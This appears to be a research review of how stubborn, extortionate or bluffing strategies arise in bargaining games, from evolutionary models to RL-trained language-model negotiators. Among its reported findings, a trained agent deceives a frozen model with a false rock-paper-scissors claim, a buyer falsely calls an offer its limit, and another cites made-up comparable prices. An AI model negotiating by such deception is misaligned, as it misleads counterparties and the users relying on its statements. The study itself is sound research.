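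The effect depends on the payoffs. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) explain in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that it favors the slower side if most starting points lie in the region where both sides retreat. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's game, a lone selfish player gets 2 and its generous partner gets 1, two generous players get 1.5 each, and two selfish players get nothing. Both sides retreat if each is selfish more than a third of the time. In the Chicken example the threshold is one half, so neither the faster nor the slower side has an advantage on average across all starting points.

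In the rebate version of Chicken, the threshold is only 20 percent. An agent that barely learns will end up holding out against a fast learner if it starts above that level, which is true of 80 percent of evenly spread starting points. The share is 67 percent in Bergstrom and Lachmann's game and 50 percent in the Chicken example. A deployed model with frozen weights is the slowest possible learner, so any counterparts that are still training adjust to it, even if no one meant it to be stubborn.

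Adding participants can reverse the result. With 20 players in each interaction, Gokhale and Traulsen found that most starting points favored the faster species, because selfishness remained worthwhile until about 94 percent of players were selfish.

The advantage may also be temporary. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) models populations in which rare mutations eventually cause a switch from one equilibrium to the other. Over that longer run, in games like Bergstrom and Lachmann's, a longer generation time no longer matters, and responding more strongly to payoffs becomes an advantage. A training run that settles into one equilibrium and stops is closer to the short run, before such switches occur.

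An agent can also be slow to give way because it responds weakly to its payoffs. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) gives an example similar to Chicken. If both players yield, each gets 1. If only one holds out, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.1. If both hold out, neither gets anything. Each player occasionally reconsiders its choice, and one responds to payoff differences eight times as strongly as the other.

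The less sensitive player earns more. When it is the one yielding, it would lose only 0.1 by holding out, so it holds out 45 percent of the time when it reconsiders. Its more sensitive opponent then usually yields to avoid getting nothing. Once the less sensitive player is getting 1.5, it would lose 0.5 by yielding, and it does so only 27 percent of the time. The more sensitive learner can earn more at other levels of sensitivity, but the example shows how an agent that learned poorly could get better terms than one that learned well.

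### Early experiments with neural networks

Experiments with neural networks from 2018 onward produced some of these patterns, though none was designed to detect stubborn types.

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained agents to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause was worth a positive or negative number of points to each side. The agents exchanged up to 30 offers, and both received a penalty if they failed to agree. A "selfish" agent's reward was its own points. A "prosocial" agent received its points only if the deal gave both sides a positive score and neither could score higher without lowering the other's score.

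Two selfish agents trained together reached agreement 88 percent of the time, but one averaged 0.69 of the maximum score and the other 0.54. Sunder and colleagues explain that two stubborn agents could never agree, so at least one had to learn to compromise. This resembles the Chicken example, except that learning speed can't explain which agent gave way, because the two agents shared one network and differed only in a label indicating which side each was playing. A small early difference between them may have grown during training.

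Selfish agents that had learned to expect concessions did badly together. Sunder and colleagues then matched the higher-scoring agent from the selfish pair with a selfish agent that had trained against a prosocial opponent. These two had not trained together, and they agreed only 59 percent of the time, scoring 0.48 and 0.42. They had reached 88 and 92 percent agreement with their own training partners.

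The low agreement rate doesn't show that either agent was a stubborn type, because the agents negotiated over several clauses at once and some failures may reflect poor coordination. The results appear to come from a single training run for each combination of rewards, so they don't show how often one agent ends up compromising.

In games with 38 human players, the two selfish agents outscored their opponents on average, by 0.58 to 0.44 and 0.61 to 0.39, but about a quarter of the negotiations failed. The humans received a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, so they had a reason to reject a profitable deal that left them behind. Their refusals are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond if they kept the money they negotiated.

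Sunder and colleagues also trained a network to choose among the four kinds of agent as a negotiation progressed, rewarding it with both sides' combined score. It learned something close to a fixed rule, starting selfishly and becoming more generous in the same sequence against every opponent.

In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained one network to make offers and another to accept or reject them. In a game with three issues and a deadline, the accepting network at first accepted every offer. Around the 1,600th round of training, it began to let negotiations fail, and both networks' rewards fell sharply. The offering network then made fairer offers.

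Chang interprets this as the emergence of a non-credible threat, one that a perfectly rational agent wouldn't carry out. Chang's agents bargained over several rounds, so rejecting an offer could win a better one in the same episode, and gradient updates could reinforce the rejection. The erosion formula seems to rule out such threats because it considers a single offer, and refusing a positive one can only lose reward.

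The sudden failures in self-play could also have started by accident, as when agents in other experiments in the same work waited for better terms and missed the deadline. The offering network may then have reacted to these failures as if they were threats. Telling these explanations apart would require testing whether the accepting network still refused low offers in the final round, when no better offer could follow. Chang also notes that the study covered only one ordering of the agents' preferences.

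*Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023) examined disagreement between agents with no conflict of interest. Two agents had to agree on one of two prizes, and both received its full value. Each saw only noisy estimates of the prizes' values. They earned nothing while they disagreed, and an episode lasted 40 turns.

Rachum and colleagues trained the two agents with PPO for 5,000 generations and measured how each responded when its partner kept insisting. The longer the partner had insisted, the more likely an agent was to give in, even when its estimate favored its original choice by 5 points on a scale of 10. Insisting was informative because an agent had more reason to hold out when it thought its preferred prize was much better.

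In another version, one agent received more accurate estimates than the other. Rachum and colleagues hoped that the better-informed agent would signal its advantage through stubbornness and that its partner would learn to defer, but neither happened. They describe their results as preliminary, and average rewards rose only slightly during training. A mimic needs an opponent that yields to insistence, but these agents had no reason to bluff, because winning an argument for the worse prize hurt them both.

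## Training against co-players that adapt

Gradient updates can reinforce holding out if an opponent gives way within the same episode. An agent that adapts to its opponents often gives way, so a hard bargainer can easily exploit it. Researchers have studied this most closely in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player can press for a larger share without explicitly demanding it.

### Extortion

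Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found rules that force an unequal division of the gains from cooperation. In their version of the game, two players earn 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets 0. One of the rules depends only on the previous round:

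| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

With these probabilities, the extorter's long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times its opponent's gain. The opponent can only raise or lower both gains together.

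| Opponent cooperates | Extorter's average payoff | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The opponent earns most by always cooperating, even though the extorter then cooperates in only 7 rounds out of 11. An opponent that learns in small steps also ends up always cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated a harsher extorter, whose gain was five times its opponent's, against an opponent that kept adjusting its strategy to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extorter reached its maximum score of 3.94, which left the opponent with 1.59.

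An extorter responds to its opponent's moves by a fixed rule. It is a commitment type if it keeps to that rule even when another would give it a higher payoff. The known-commitment test can check this. For example, against an opponent committed to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, both players get the same long-run average payoff. The extorter's rule makes its gain above 1 three times its opponent's, so their payoffs can be equal only if both gains are zero, which leaves each player with 1. An adaptive agent that knew it was facing tit-for-tat would cooperate and get 3. If the extorter also switches to cooperation, it was only a mimic.

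This extorter insists on three-quarters of the gains, but it is not quite a stubborn type, because extorters don't reject every outcome below a fixed share of the total. It still has the stubborn type's main weakness, since two such extorters hold each other to a payoff of 1, just as two agents that each insist on 60 of a rebate of 100 get nothing.

This weakness limits extortion in evolving populations. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) explains that a strategy meets copies of itself more often as it spreads, and extorters gain nothing from one another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extorters evolve into less coercive strategies, although those that can recognize each other may persist. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*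 (2013), related strategies that forgive defection took over in all but the smallest populations. Extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations. Purchasing agents that bargain only with selling agents would be in this position, since they would never meet each other.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Reinforcement learning can produce agents that extort others without being designed to. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* compared naive learners, which ignore their effect on other agents' learning, with learning-aware agents, whose long episodes include their opponents' updates. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even when they began by always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents also learned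 to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues showed that the naive learners aren't necessary, because in-context adaptation can replace their weight updates. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and its partner lost 1. The learning agents were small neural networks that could use the whole history of the current game.

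These agents played half their episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed random strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five cooperation probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents received no label showing which kind of opponent they faced.

Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, reinforces actions that turn out better than the agent estimated. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the course of a game. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, favors moves with better predicted results, and retrains the network on the games it has played. With both algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with one another.

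Two variations of the experiment ended in mutual defection instead. In one, the agents were told at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and if it was a fixed strategy, they also saw its five probabilities. In the other, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so the learners met only each other. Neither variation gave agents a reason to learn to identify an opponent from its play. Without that ability, they didn't adapt during a game in ways another agent could exploit.

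Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by training the stages separately. They started with an agent trained only against the random fixed strategies, which had learned to find the best reply to each. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, getting its partner to cooperate on unequal terms.

The PPI extorter averaged about 0.9 per round, more than its partner but slightly less than it would have received from mutual cooperation. The A2C version averaged about 1.25, but its play was irregular. Weis and colleagues suspect it used a complex strategy tailored to that opponent, so this result is weaker evidence of a general tendency toward extortion.

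Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Each got the other to cooperate more during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. PPI agents reached cooperation this way, but A2C agents sometimes fell back into mutual defection after cooperating, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

Mutual extortion can also fail in the prisoner's dilemma for another reason. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* tested LOLA, the algorithm by Foerster and colleagues that adds the opponent's next update to the gradient. LOLA agents learned to cooperate when they looked only a few updates ahead, but when they looked many updates ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. With the longer lookahead, the algorithm was training each agent against an imagined opponent that had already had time to give in,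 when the real opponent had not yet had that time.

In these experiments, an agent that has learned to extort can therefore stop doing so after further training against other extorters. A developer who trained an agent only against a frozen adaptive model would end training while the agent was still an extorter.

### What fixed and yielding opponents teach

An agent trained against fixed opponents learns to give way, which rewards its next opponent for being firm. Suppose two purchasing agents divide a rebate of 100 in each of 100 bargains. One has trained against fixed demands and opens by asking for 50, but accepts 40 once it concludes that its opponent won't lower its demand. The other always demands 60. If the first agent takes k bargains to give way, the second earns nothing from those and 60 from each of the rest, for a total of 60 × (100 − k). An equal split throughout would earn it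 5,000, so insisting on 60 pays more if the first agent gives way within 16 bargains.

Firmness has the same advantage in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players prefer different meeting places but get nothing if they go to different ones. If one agent always goes to its favorite place, a learner does best to join it. But two such agents never meet, so both earn 0.

Whether training against firm demands teaches an agent to yield depends on how many of those demands are bluffs. Suppose an agent repeatedly bargains with the same opponent over how to split 100, and earns nothing when it refuses an offer. Some opponents always insist on 60, while others demand 60 but settle for 40 after three refusals. Accepting 40 in all 100 bargains earns the agent 4,000. Refusing the first three times earns 5,820 if the opponent is bluffing and 3,880 if it isn't, so refusing earns more on average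 if more than about 6 percent of opponents are bluffing. With only ten bargains per episode, the threshold is about 86 percent. An agent trained in short episodes, or only against demands that never moved, would therefore be easier to exploit than one that had often seen opponents back down.

The cooperation that Weis and colleagues observed at the end of their experiments may not carry over to bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent presses the other to cooperate more, and if both comply, they get the highest possible total and split it equally. In the Nash demand game, each presses the other to ask for less. If both comply and ask for 40, they leave 20 of the 100 unclaimed, and either could take it by asking for 60. The agents must still choose among several efficient divisions, and they disagree about which is best.

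### Opponent shaping in Chicken

Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent trains to influence how its opponent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried it with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One of their games was a repeated version of Chicken with these payoffs, the row agent's first:

| | Swerves | Goes straight |
|---|---|---|
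| **Swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Goes straight** | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

The naive learner updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so its reward included the effects of its opponent's learning. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, and the opponent learned to swerve. The shaper ended up averaging 2.98 per round and the opponent 1.01. This worked whether the opponent initially swerved about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. The penalty for a crash is so large in this game that swerving is the better reply to anyone who goes straight more than one round in seven.

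When two naive learners trained together, each run settled on one agent going straight and the other swerving. Which agent yielded could depend on the arbitrary choice of letters for the moves. In one comparison, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the first agent a summary of earlier play, and it won four of five runs. When they changed the second agent's letters from S and G to N and M, that agent went straight more often at the start of training and won all five runs, even though the first agent still had the summary. A developer might mistake this kind of accidental advantage for better bargaining skill.

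These experiments don't show whether the shaper had become a stubborn type, because it trained against opponents that learned to swerve. To find out, one would have to see what it did against an opponent it knew would never swerve. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) suggests that shaping could lead to real commitment in Chicken. It reports that one LOLA learner could steer another into yielding, and it describes moving toward unconditional defection as a promising strategy, like "throwing the steering wheel out the window".

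The danger appears when both agents try this. A later version of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a repeated game of Chicken in which each agent lost 4 points in a crash. One agent used LOQA, a shaping algorithm that estimates how much its opponent values each move and tries to change those values. The other agent also modeled its opponent and predicted that it would concede. Neither conceded, and both kept defecting. The result held when the researchers varied LOQA's settings, such as its learning rate.

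Mutual pressure led to cooperation in some prisoner's dilemma experiments but to deadlock in this Chicken experiment. The algorithms also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the choice of game caused the difference. But the results are consistent with the games' different incentives, because an agent that backs down alone in Chicken gives its opponent the better outcome.

### A fixed rule that rewards cooperation

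Training against a frozen opponent can also produce a cooperative agent, if the opponent's rule rewards cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), language models divided ten coins in each round. One agent valued each coin at 10 and the other at 1, and which agent had the higher value varied from round to round. The agents exchanged messages about their private values before each named a number of coins. Over many rounds, both did best if all the coins went to whichever agent valued them more, which gave each agent an average value of 50 per round.

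Ordinary reinforcement learning instead taught the agents to ask for every coin, and they averaged only 27.5. The rules made this apparently extreme stubbornness safe. When the requests totaled more than ten, the game divided the coins in proportion to them, so two agents that each asked for everything got five coins apiece. In the Nash demand game, they would have received nothing.

Piche and colleagues then trained an agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. The agent's reward rose during training while the frozen model's fell. Some of this change came from deception rather than firmness. The values depended on a rock-paper-scissors hand, and the trained agent sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, which the frozen model accepted.

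An agent trained with Advantage Alignment was much harder to exploit. This shaping method encourages an agent to help its opponent when their recent dealings have gone well for the agent, and to do the opposite when they have gone badly. The trained agent punished greedy proposals and returned to cooperation when its opponent did. When Piche and colleagues froze it and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new agent learned to cooperate.

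The method isn't fully reliable, since two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play. Still, the experiment shows that a frozen policy can influence learners without demanding an unequal share. Its effect on them depends on which behavior its rule rewards.

### Agents that disagree about what is fair

A policy that punishes unfair behavior needs a standard of fairness, and in bargaining two reasonable standards may conflict. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem among agents that had trained separately. One of their games was a lopsided version of Battle of the Sexes, which they call Bach or Stravinsky:

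| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each of three outcomes can be defended on a different principle. Meeting at the Bach concert gives the highest total, 5. Meeting at the Stravinsky concert gives a lower total but divides it equally. Tossing a coin to choose between the concerts gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, the measure John Nash proposed for bargaining.

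Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents on a repeated version of the game. Different runs settled on different concerts, so agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate. LOLA agents from separate runs did cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents in both games could see the previous round, so they had enough information to notice a mismatch. But they had trained only with partners that came to share their convention, so they had little opportunity to learn how to resolve a mismatch.

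These agents behaved like stubborn types when paired with strangers, although no one had rewarded them for refusing. This supports a version of the fixed-rule claim in which a trained policy follows one way of dividing the gains because it never trained with a partner that used another. The agents need not be greedy to behave this way, since the outcome with the highest total and the outcome with equal shares are both defensible.

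Stastny and colleagues also used a form of tit-for-tat in which the designer chooses the standard of fairness. The agent learns to cooperate by that standard and to punish departures from it. They tested this method in a game where two agents collect coins on a grid. The outcome with the highest total favored one agent, while a more equal division let the other take some extra coins. Scores ran from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best result under either standard.

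Pairs of agents from separate training runs scored 0.82 when both aimed for the highest total. They scored only 0.12 when one aimed for the highest total and the other for a more equal division, because one treated the other's attempt at fairness as defection and punished it. When they swapped standards, they scored 0.92, probably because each was now following the standard that favored its partner, so neither saw anything to punish.

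Stastny and colleagues solved most of the problem by building more flexible agents, which accepted both standards and could switch when they detected that a partner was using a different one. Two such agents scored 0.91. But when a flexible agent meets one that accepts only a single standard, the flexible agent ends up following that standard. A developer who expects to face flexible agents therefore has a reason to deploy an inflexible one, and if two developers reason this way, their agents may fail to agree.

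Stastny and colleagues show that no training method can fully avoid this trade-off. Suppose the row agent in the concert game insists on Bach and the column agent on Stravinsky, and each policy is the best reply to a partner that shares its standard. The row agent can't average more than 2 against the column agent. If it did, insisting on Bach would be a better reply to the column agent than accepting Stravinsky, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, the column agent can't average more than 1. Together they get at most 3, although agreeing on either concert would have given them at least 4.

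In the rebate example, two agents that each insist on 60 can average at most 40 each under the same conditions. An adaptive agent expects the same amount in the tied war of attrition, where both sides might be stubborn. To settle such disagreements at a smaller loss, agents would have to be more accommodating, and a partner could then gain by insisting on its own standard.

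## Language models trained to negotiate

Language models trained as assistants are often accommodating, which makes them easy to exploit. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, had a model with 4 billion parameters haggle on a user's behalf. In one price game, its opening offers averaged 96 percent of the most it could pay, and 62 percent of its opening messages revealed that limit or mentioned its budget. In another, the buyer hoped to pay $209 for an item listed at $275, opened at $209, and ended up paying $275. Hua and colleagues blame these results on habits that suit an assistant, such as openness and eagerness to agree.

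Larger models have shown the same tendency. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a board game where players conquer territory and make private, non-binding deals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, made 80 percent of its deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56 percent for people. Per deal, the models also promised to send troops to help an opponent about six times as often as people did.

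Newer assistants may not concede so readily. In the first of the two price games, GPT-5.2 captured 73 percent of the available surplus, while the later GPT-5.5 captured 98.5 percent.

### A buyer trained against one seller

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to bargain harder. Their buyer was a version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, with 30 billion parameters. The seller was another copy of the model, and its policy stayed the same throughout. They negotiated over products listed on Amazon, with 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer knew its budget B and the seller knew its cost C, but neither knew the other's figure. The buyer could send at most six messages. If the two agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

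R = (B − P) / |B − C|

A failed negotiation earned 0. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. In some cases the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, so any deal gave a negative reward and the buyer's best choice was to walk away.

One test product was a bottle of cologne. The buyer had a budget of $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The buyer's reward was 26 / 32.76, or 0.79, at a price of $30, 0.18 at $50, and zero at $56. The buyer therefore did better to accept $50 than to get no deal, so this reward gives it no reason to refuse $50 to the end.

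The reward gives the buyer only a weak reason to avoid failed negotiations. Against the same seller, GPT-5.4 won 44 percent of the surplus and the trained buyer won 84 percent. A buyer that raised its share by that much could lose nearly half of its deals before its average reward fell.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), had the buyer negotiate for each product eight times and reinforced the attempts that did better than the group's average. If seven attempts fail and one earns 0.9, the update reinforces whatever distinguished the successful one, such as a better argument or a timely concession. If all eight fail, they all equal the average and provide no training signal.

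Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. The untrained buyer model opened close to its budget, but over the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower. Between updates 12 and 20, it opened so low that the seller kept refusing, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The buyer's average reward stopped rising because its few excellent deals only offset its many failures. Between updates 20 and 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and reached more deals. It then lowered them again, but the deal rate stayed at about 90 percent until training ended at update 60.

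Each update used 512 negotiations, so the deadlock lasted for roughly 4,000. A developer who stopped training then would have deployed a buyer that looked much more like a stubborn type than the final one did. The deadlock ended with the buyer making concessions because the seller couldn't learn from one negotiation to the next. A seller also being trained might have learned to ask for less, and the buyer's refusals would then have led to lower prices.

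Liu and colleagues attribute the renewed toughness to persuasion, with the buyer talking the seller down over longer negotiations. Their own breakdown casts some doubt on this, because where a deal was possible, negotiations were longest around update 20 and settled at a shorter length in the final phase. The buyer may instead have found offers and phrases that made this particular seller give in quickly.

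Liu and colleagues tested whether the training carried over by having the buyer negotiate with GPT-5.4, which it had never faced, and with a Qwen3 seller instructed to be stubborn and refuse almost every offer. The table gives the deal rate and the buyer's average reward.

| Buyer | Familiar seller | GPT-5.4 seller | "Unyielding" seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 73.4%, 0.01 | 60.5%, −0.27 | 0.8%, −0.37 |
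| Trained Qwen3 | 92.0%, 0.77 | 75.0%, 0.41 | 40.0%, 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8%, 0.40 | 91.4%, 0.18 | 6.6%, 0.03 |

The trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 in every column, although part of its advantage over the familiar seller didn't carry over to the new one.

Liu and colleagues report an average reward of 0.41 for the trained buyer, but they give the same number, 0.408, for its share of the surplus in successful deals. They can't both be right, because a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing. If the share is correct, the average reward was at most 0.31. If the reward is correct, the buyer won about 54 percent of the surplus in each successful deal. The GPT-5.4 buyer's figures have the same problem, but the trained buyer did better whether the shares or the rewards are correct.

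The trained buyer gained less than the seller lost. Suppose each possible deal is worth 100 to the two sides together. When GPT-5.4 bought from GPT-5.4, the two sides together earned an average of 91 per negotiation. With the trained buyer, they earned only 75, because more negotiations failed. The buyer earned between 14 and 23 more than GPT-5.4 had, depending on which figure is correct, and the seller earned between 30 and 39 less. The buyer's reward didn't include the seller's loss, so training didn't penalize the buyer for causing it.

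### Firmness in six games

Hua and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model separately in each of six games. In Craigslist, which was based on real postings, and Marketplace, players negotiated the price of an item. In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, two players divided a set of items. In the other two games, players negotiated the terms of a job or looked for a time to meet. The researchers used PPO, with a single reward at the end of each negotiation.

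On Craigslist, PPO alone didn't work. Only 3 percent of the untrained buyer's opening offers were below its target price, so training had few low openings to reinforce. Hua and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example negotiations, and then applied PPO. The next table shows the buyer's average offers at each stage, converted to dollars for an item listed at $275 with a target price of $209.

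| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After imitation and PPO | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The fully trained buyer stayed below its target for longer, which Hua and colleagues describe as slower concession. But it raised its offer by $99 over four rounds, while the untrained buyer raised its offer by only $27. Training gave the buyer more room to concede, and it used that room. (The later averages cover only negotiations that lasted that long, so they may overrepresent difficult sellers.)

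The untrained buyer revealed its target price in 53 percent of its messages. After imitation training, it did so in only 1 percent and began citing the prices of comparable items, some of which it made up. After PPO, it used expressions such as "final offer" and "firm limit" in 13.3 percent of messages. By a broader count, its use of firm language rose from 3 to 23 percent.

PPO didn't increase firm language everywhere. In Deal-or-No-Deal, it appeared in 2 percent of the untrained model's messages, 23 percent after imitation, and 2 percent after PPO. The PPO model kept the items it valued most when an opponent rejected its proposal, but it failed to reach agreement in only 0.5 percent of games, compared with 4.5 percent for the model trained only by imitation.

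In the meeting game, by contrast, training made agreement less common. The trained agent scheduled a meeting in 74 percent of games, compared with 92 percent for a model trained only on Marketplace. But the share of games that ended with the user's best possible time rose from 16 to 38 percent.

The reward explains much of this. It was 0 both for failing to schedule a meeting and for scheduling one at the possible time the user liked least, so the agent lost no reward by refusing that time. In the comparison model's games, 55 percent ended in a meeting that earned 0, and 8 percent ended with no meeting. After training, 9 percent ended in a meeting that earned 0, and 26 percent ended with no meeting. This agent would serve a user badly if they preferred an inconvenient meeting to none, but its reward encouraged this behavior.

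Reward design could also affect firmness in the two games of dividing items and in the job negotiation. There, Hua and colleagues calculated the reward as

r = [σ((z − m) / 0.2) − σ(−m / 0.2)] / [σ((1 − m) / 0.2) − σ(−m / 0.2)]

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), z is the agent's result on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is its result under a fair and efficient reference deal. The reward rises fastest when z is near m, which helps training distinguish ordinary deals from slightly better ones.

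The curved reward also makes a poor deal less attractive. Suppose m is 0.5 and an opponent offers the agent 0.2. If the reward were z, the agent should hold out for 0.5 when its chance of success is above 40 percent. With the curved reward, the offer of 0.2 is worth only about 0.13, while 0.5 is still worth 0.5. The agent should now hold out when its chance of success is above 25 percent, so it can become tougher even if its opponents don't change.

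The effects of training carried over unevenly between games. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning better results for the user.

| Training game | Test game | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.491 |
| Marketplace | Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.502 |
| Marketplace | Job negotiation | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| Meeting times | Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.167 |
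| Meeting times | Job negotiation | 0.479 | 0.311 |

Training on either price game improved results in the other, which suggests that the model learned to haggle over prices rather than to bargain better in general. Training on meeting times could have hurt results in other games because the model carried over a habit of refusing deals to games where refusing lowers the score. Scores alone can't confirm this, because a model that accepted bad deals would score poorly too. Comparing deal rates would help distinguish the two explanations.

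### Fixed demand, bluff or concession

Neither team ran the known-commitment, cost or no-audience test, but their experiments offer partial evidence on each.

The unyielding seller most resembled a committed opponent. The trained buyer reached a deal with it 40 percent of the time, while no other model exceeded about 8 percent. The buyer's reward of 0.12 implies that it kept about a third of the surplus in those deals, compared with 84 percent against the familiar seller. A stubborn type that demanded 84 percent would have refused those deals.

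The other 60 percent of negotiations don't show that the buyer was stubborn, because a seller that holds out for the list price may be asking for more than the buyer's whole budget. The cologne, for example, had a list price of $70, so a buyer with $56 could not have accepted that price. To test known commitment properly, the experimenter could tell the buyer that the seller will never go below $50 and see whether the buyer pays that much.

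The cost test would be most useful in the meeting game, where refusing the user's least favorite time carried no penalty. The experimenter could tell the agent that the user would lose a client if no meeting was scheduled. An adaptive agent should then accept the inconvenient time, while an agent with a fixed habit of refusing would still turn it down.

For the no-audience test, each negotiation was a separate training episode, so the agents had no reputation with later opponents to protect. Their firmness could only help them within the current negotiation, where the opponent could still give way. Liu and colleagues' setup allows a stricter test at the buyer's sixth and last message, when quitting gains the buyer nothing if the seller's latest price is below the budget.

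The best evidence of bluffing comes from the cologne negotiation. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher." In its private notes from the same turn, the buyer called the seller's latest price of $35 viable because it was within the budget. The seller accepted $30. This was mimicry in the sense used here, since the buyer claimed a limit it apparently didn't have. But Liu and colleagues chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the buyer bluffed.

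Hua and colleagues call what their agents learned "utility-sensitive concession", meaning that the agents gave up things of little value to the user and protected the rest. In the job negotiation, the trained agent held firm on position, workplace and company but bargained over salary and holidays. The worker got its preferred workplace in about 70 percent of agreements, up from 39 percent.

This rules out a crude refusal to compromise, but it doesn't show that the agents adapted to their opponents. A stubborn type could trade away unimportant terms and still insist on a fixed total value. An agent could also follow a set schedule of concessions, whatever the other side did. An experimenter could check for this by varying how quickly the seller lowers its price and seeing whether the buyer's offers change.

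Another experiment by Hua and colleagues gives some reason to expect adaptation. They trained models to write down what the opponent wanted and how it would probably respond to the next move. Models that predicted the opponent's response more accurately tended to negotiate better, while accuracy about the opponent's preferences made little difference. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that negotiators could represent an opponent's preferences without benefiting from doing so. A stubborn type has no use for either kind of prediction, whereas a mimic needs to know whether its opponent is about to give way. This is only a correlation, and the better predictors may have been better models in other ways.

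These results fit the mimicry claim better than the fixed-rule claim. They also suggest that mimicry will work only for a limited time. Agents that call an offer final and then improve it resemble the soft types in Wolitzky's model. If such agents become common, opponents will have good reason to ignore the words "final offer", even from an agent that will not improve its offer.

### When both sides become tougher

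O'Neill and colleagues tested whether demanding more helps against other language models. Each game had four players, each with a secret goal of conquering two regions of the map. Players could promise each other troops, information or peace, but nothing forced them to keep their word. The researchers used a prompt, rather than training, to make an agent propose deals that favored itself more.

The more demanding agent won 50 of 162 games, or 30.9 percent, while the ordinary agent won 36, or 22.2 percent, from the same starting positions. The demanding agent still closed 95 percent of its negotiations, compared with 94 percent before, and it accepted an opponent's first proposal much less often. The difference in wins is statistically significant, but it is only 14 games, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

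An agent that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3 percent of its games, so toughness helped only if an agent still reached agreements. This was easy because the other agents almost always agreed.

That would be harder if every agent had learned to bargain this way. Liu and colleagues kept their seller fixed, and neither they nor Hua and colleagues report negotiations between two agents both trained to be tougher. The Craigslist offers give a rough idea of what might happen if the buyer faced a seller that mirrored it, starting as far above the list price as the buyer starts below its target and conceding at the same rate. After four offers each, two untrained agents would be about $7 apart, at $239 and $245, while two trained agents would be about $65 apart, at $210 and $274.

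The trained agents might still agree if they had time to keep conceding, and adaptive agents wouldn't follow these average offers exactly. But in negotiations limited to six messages, the agents would have to close most of the gap in the last two.

Training both sides together could teach them to compromise. In Sunder and colleagues' experiments, when two selfish agents trained together, one learned to compromise, but selfish agents that had trained with different partners agreed far less often. Language-model buyers and sellers from different developers would also meet without having trained together.

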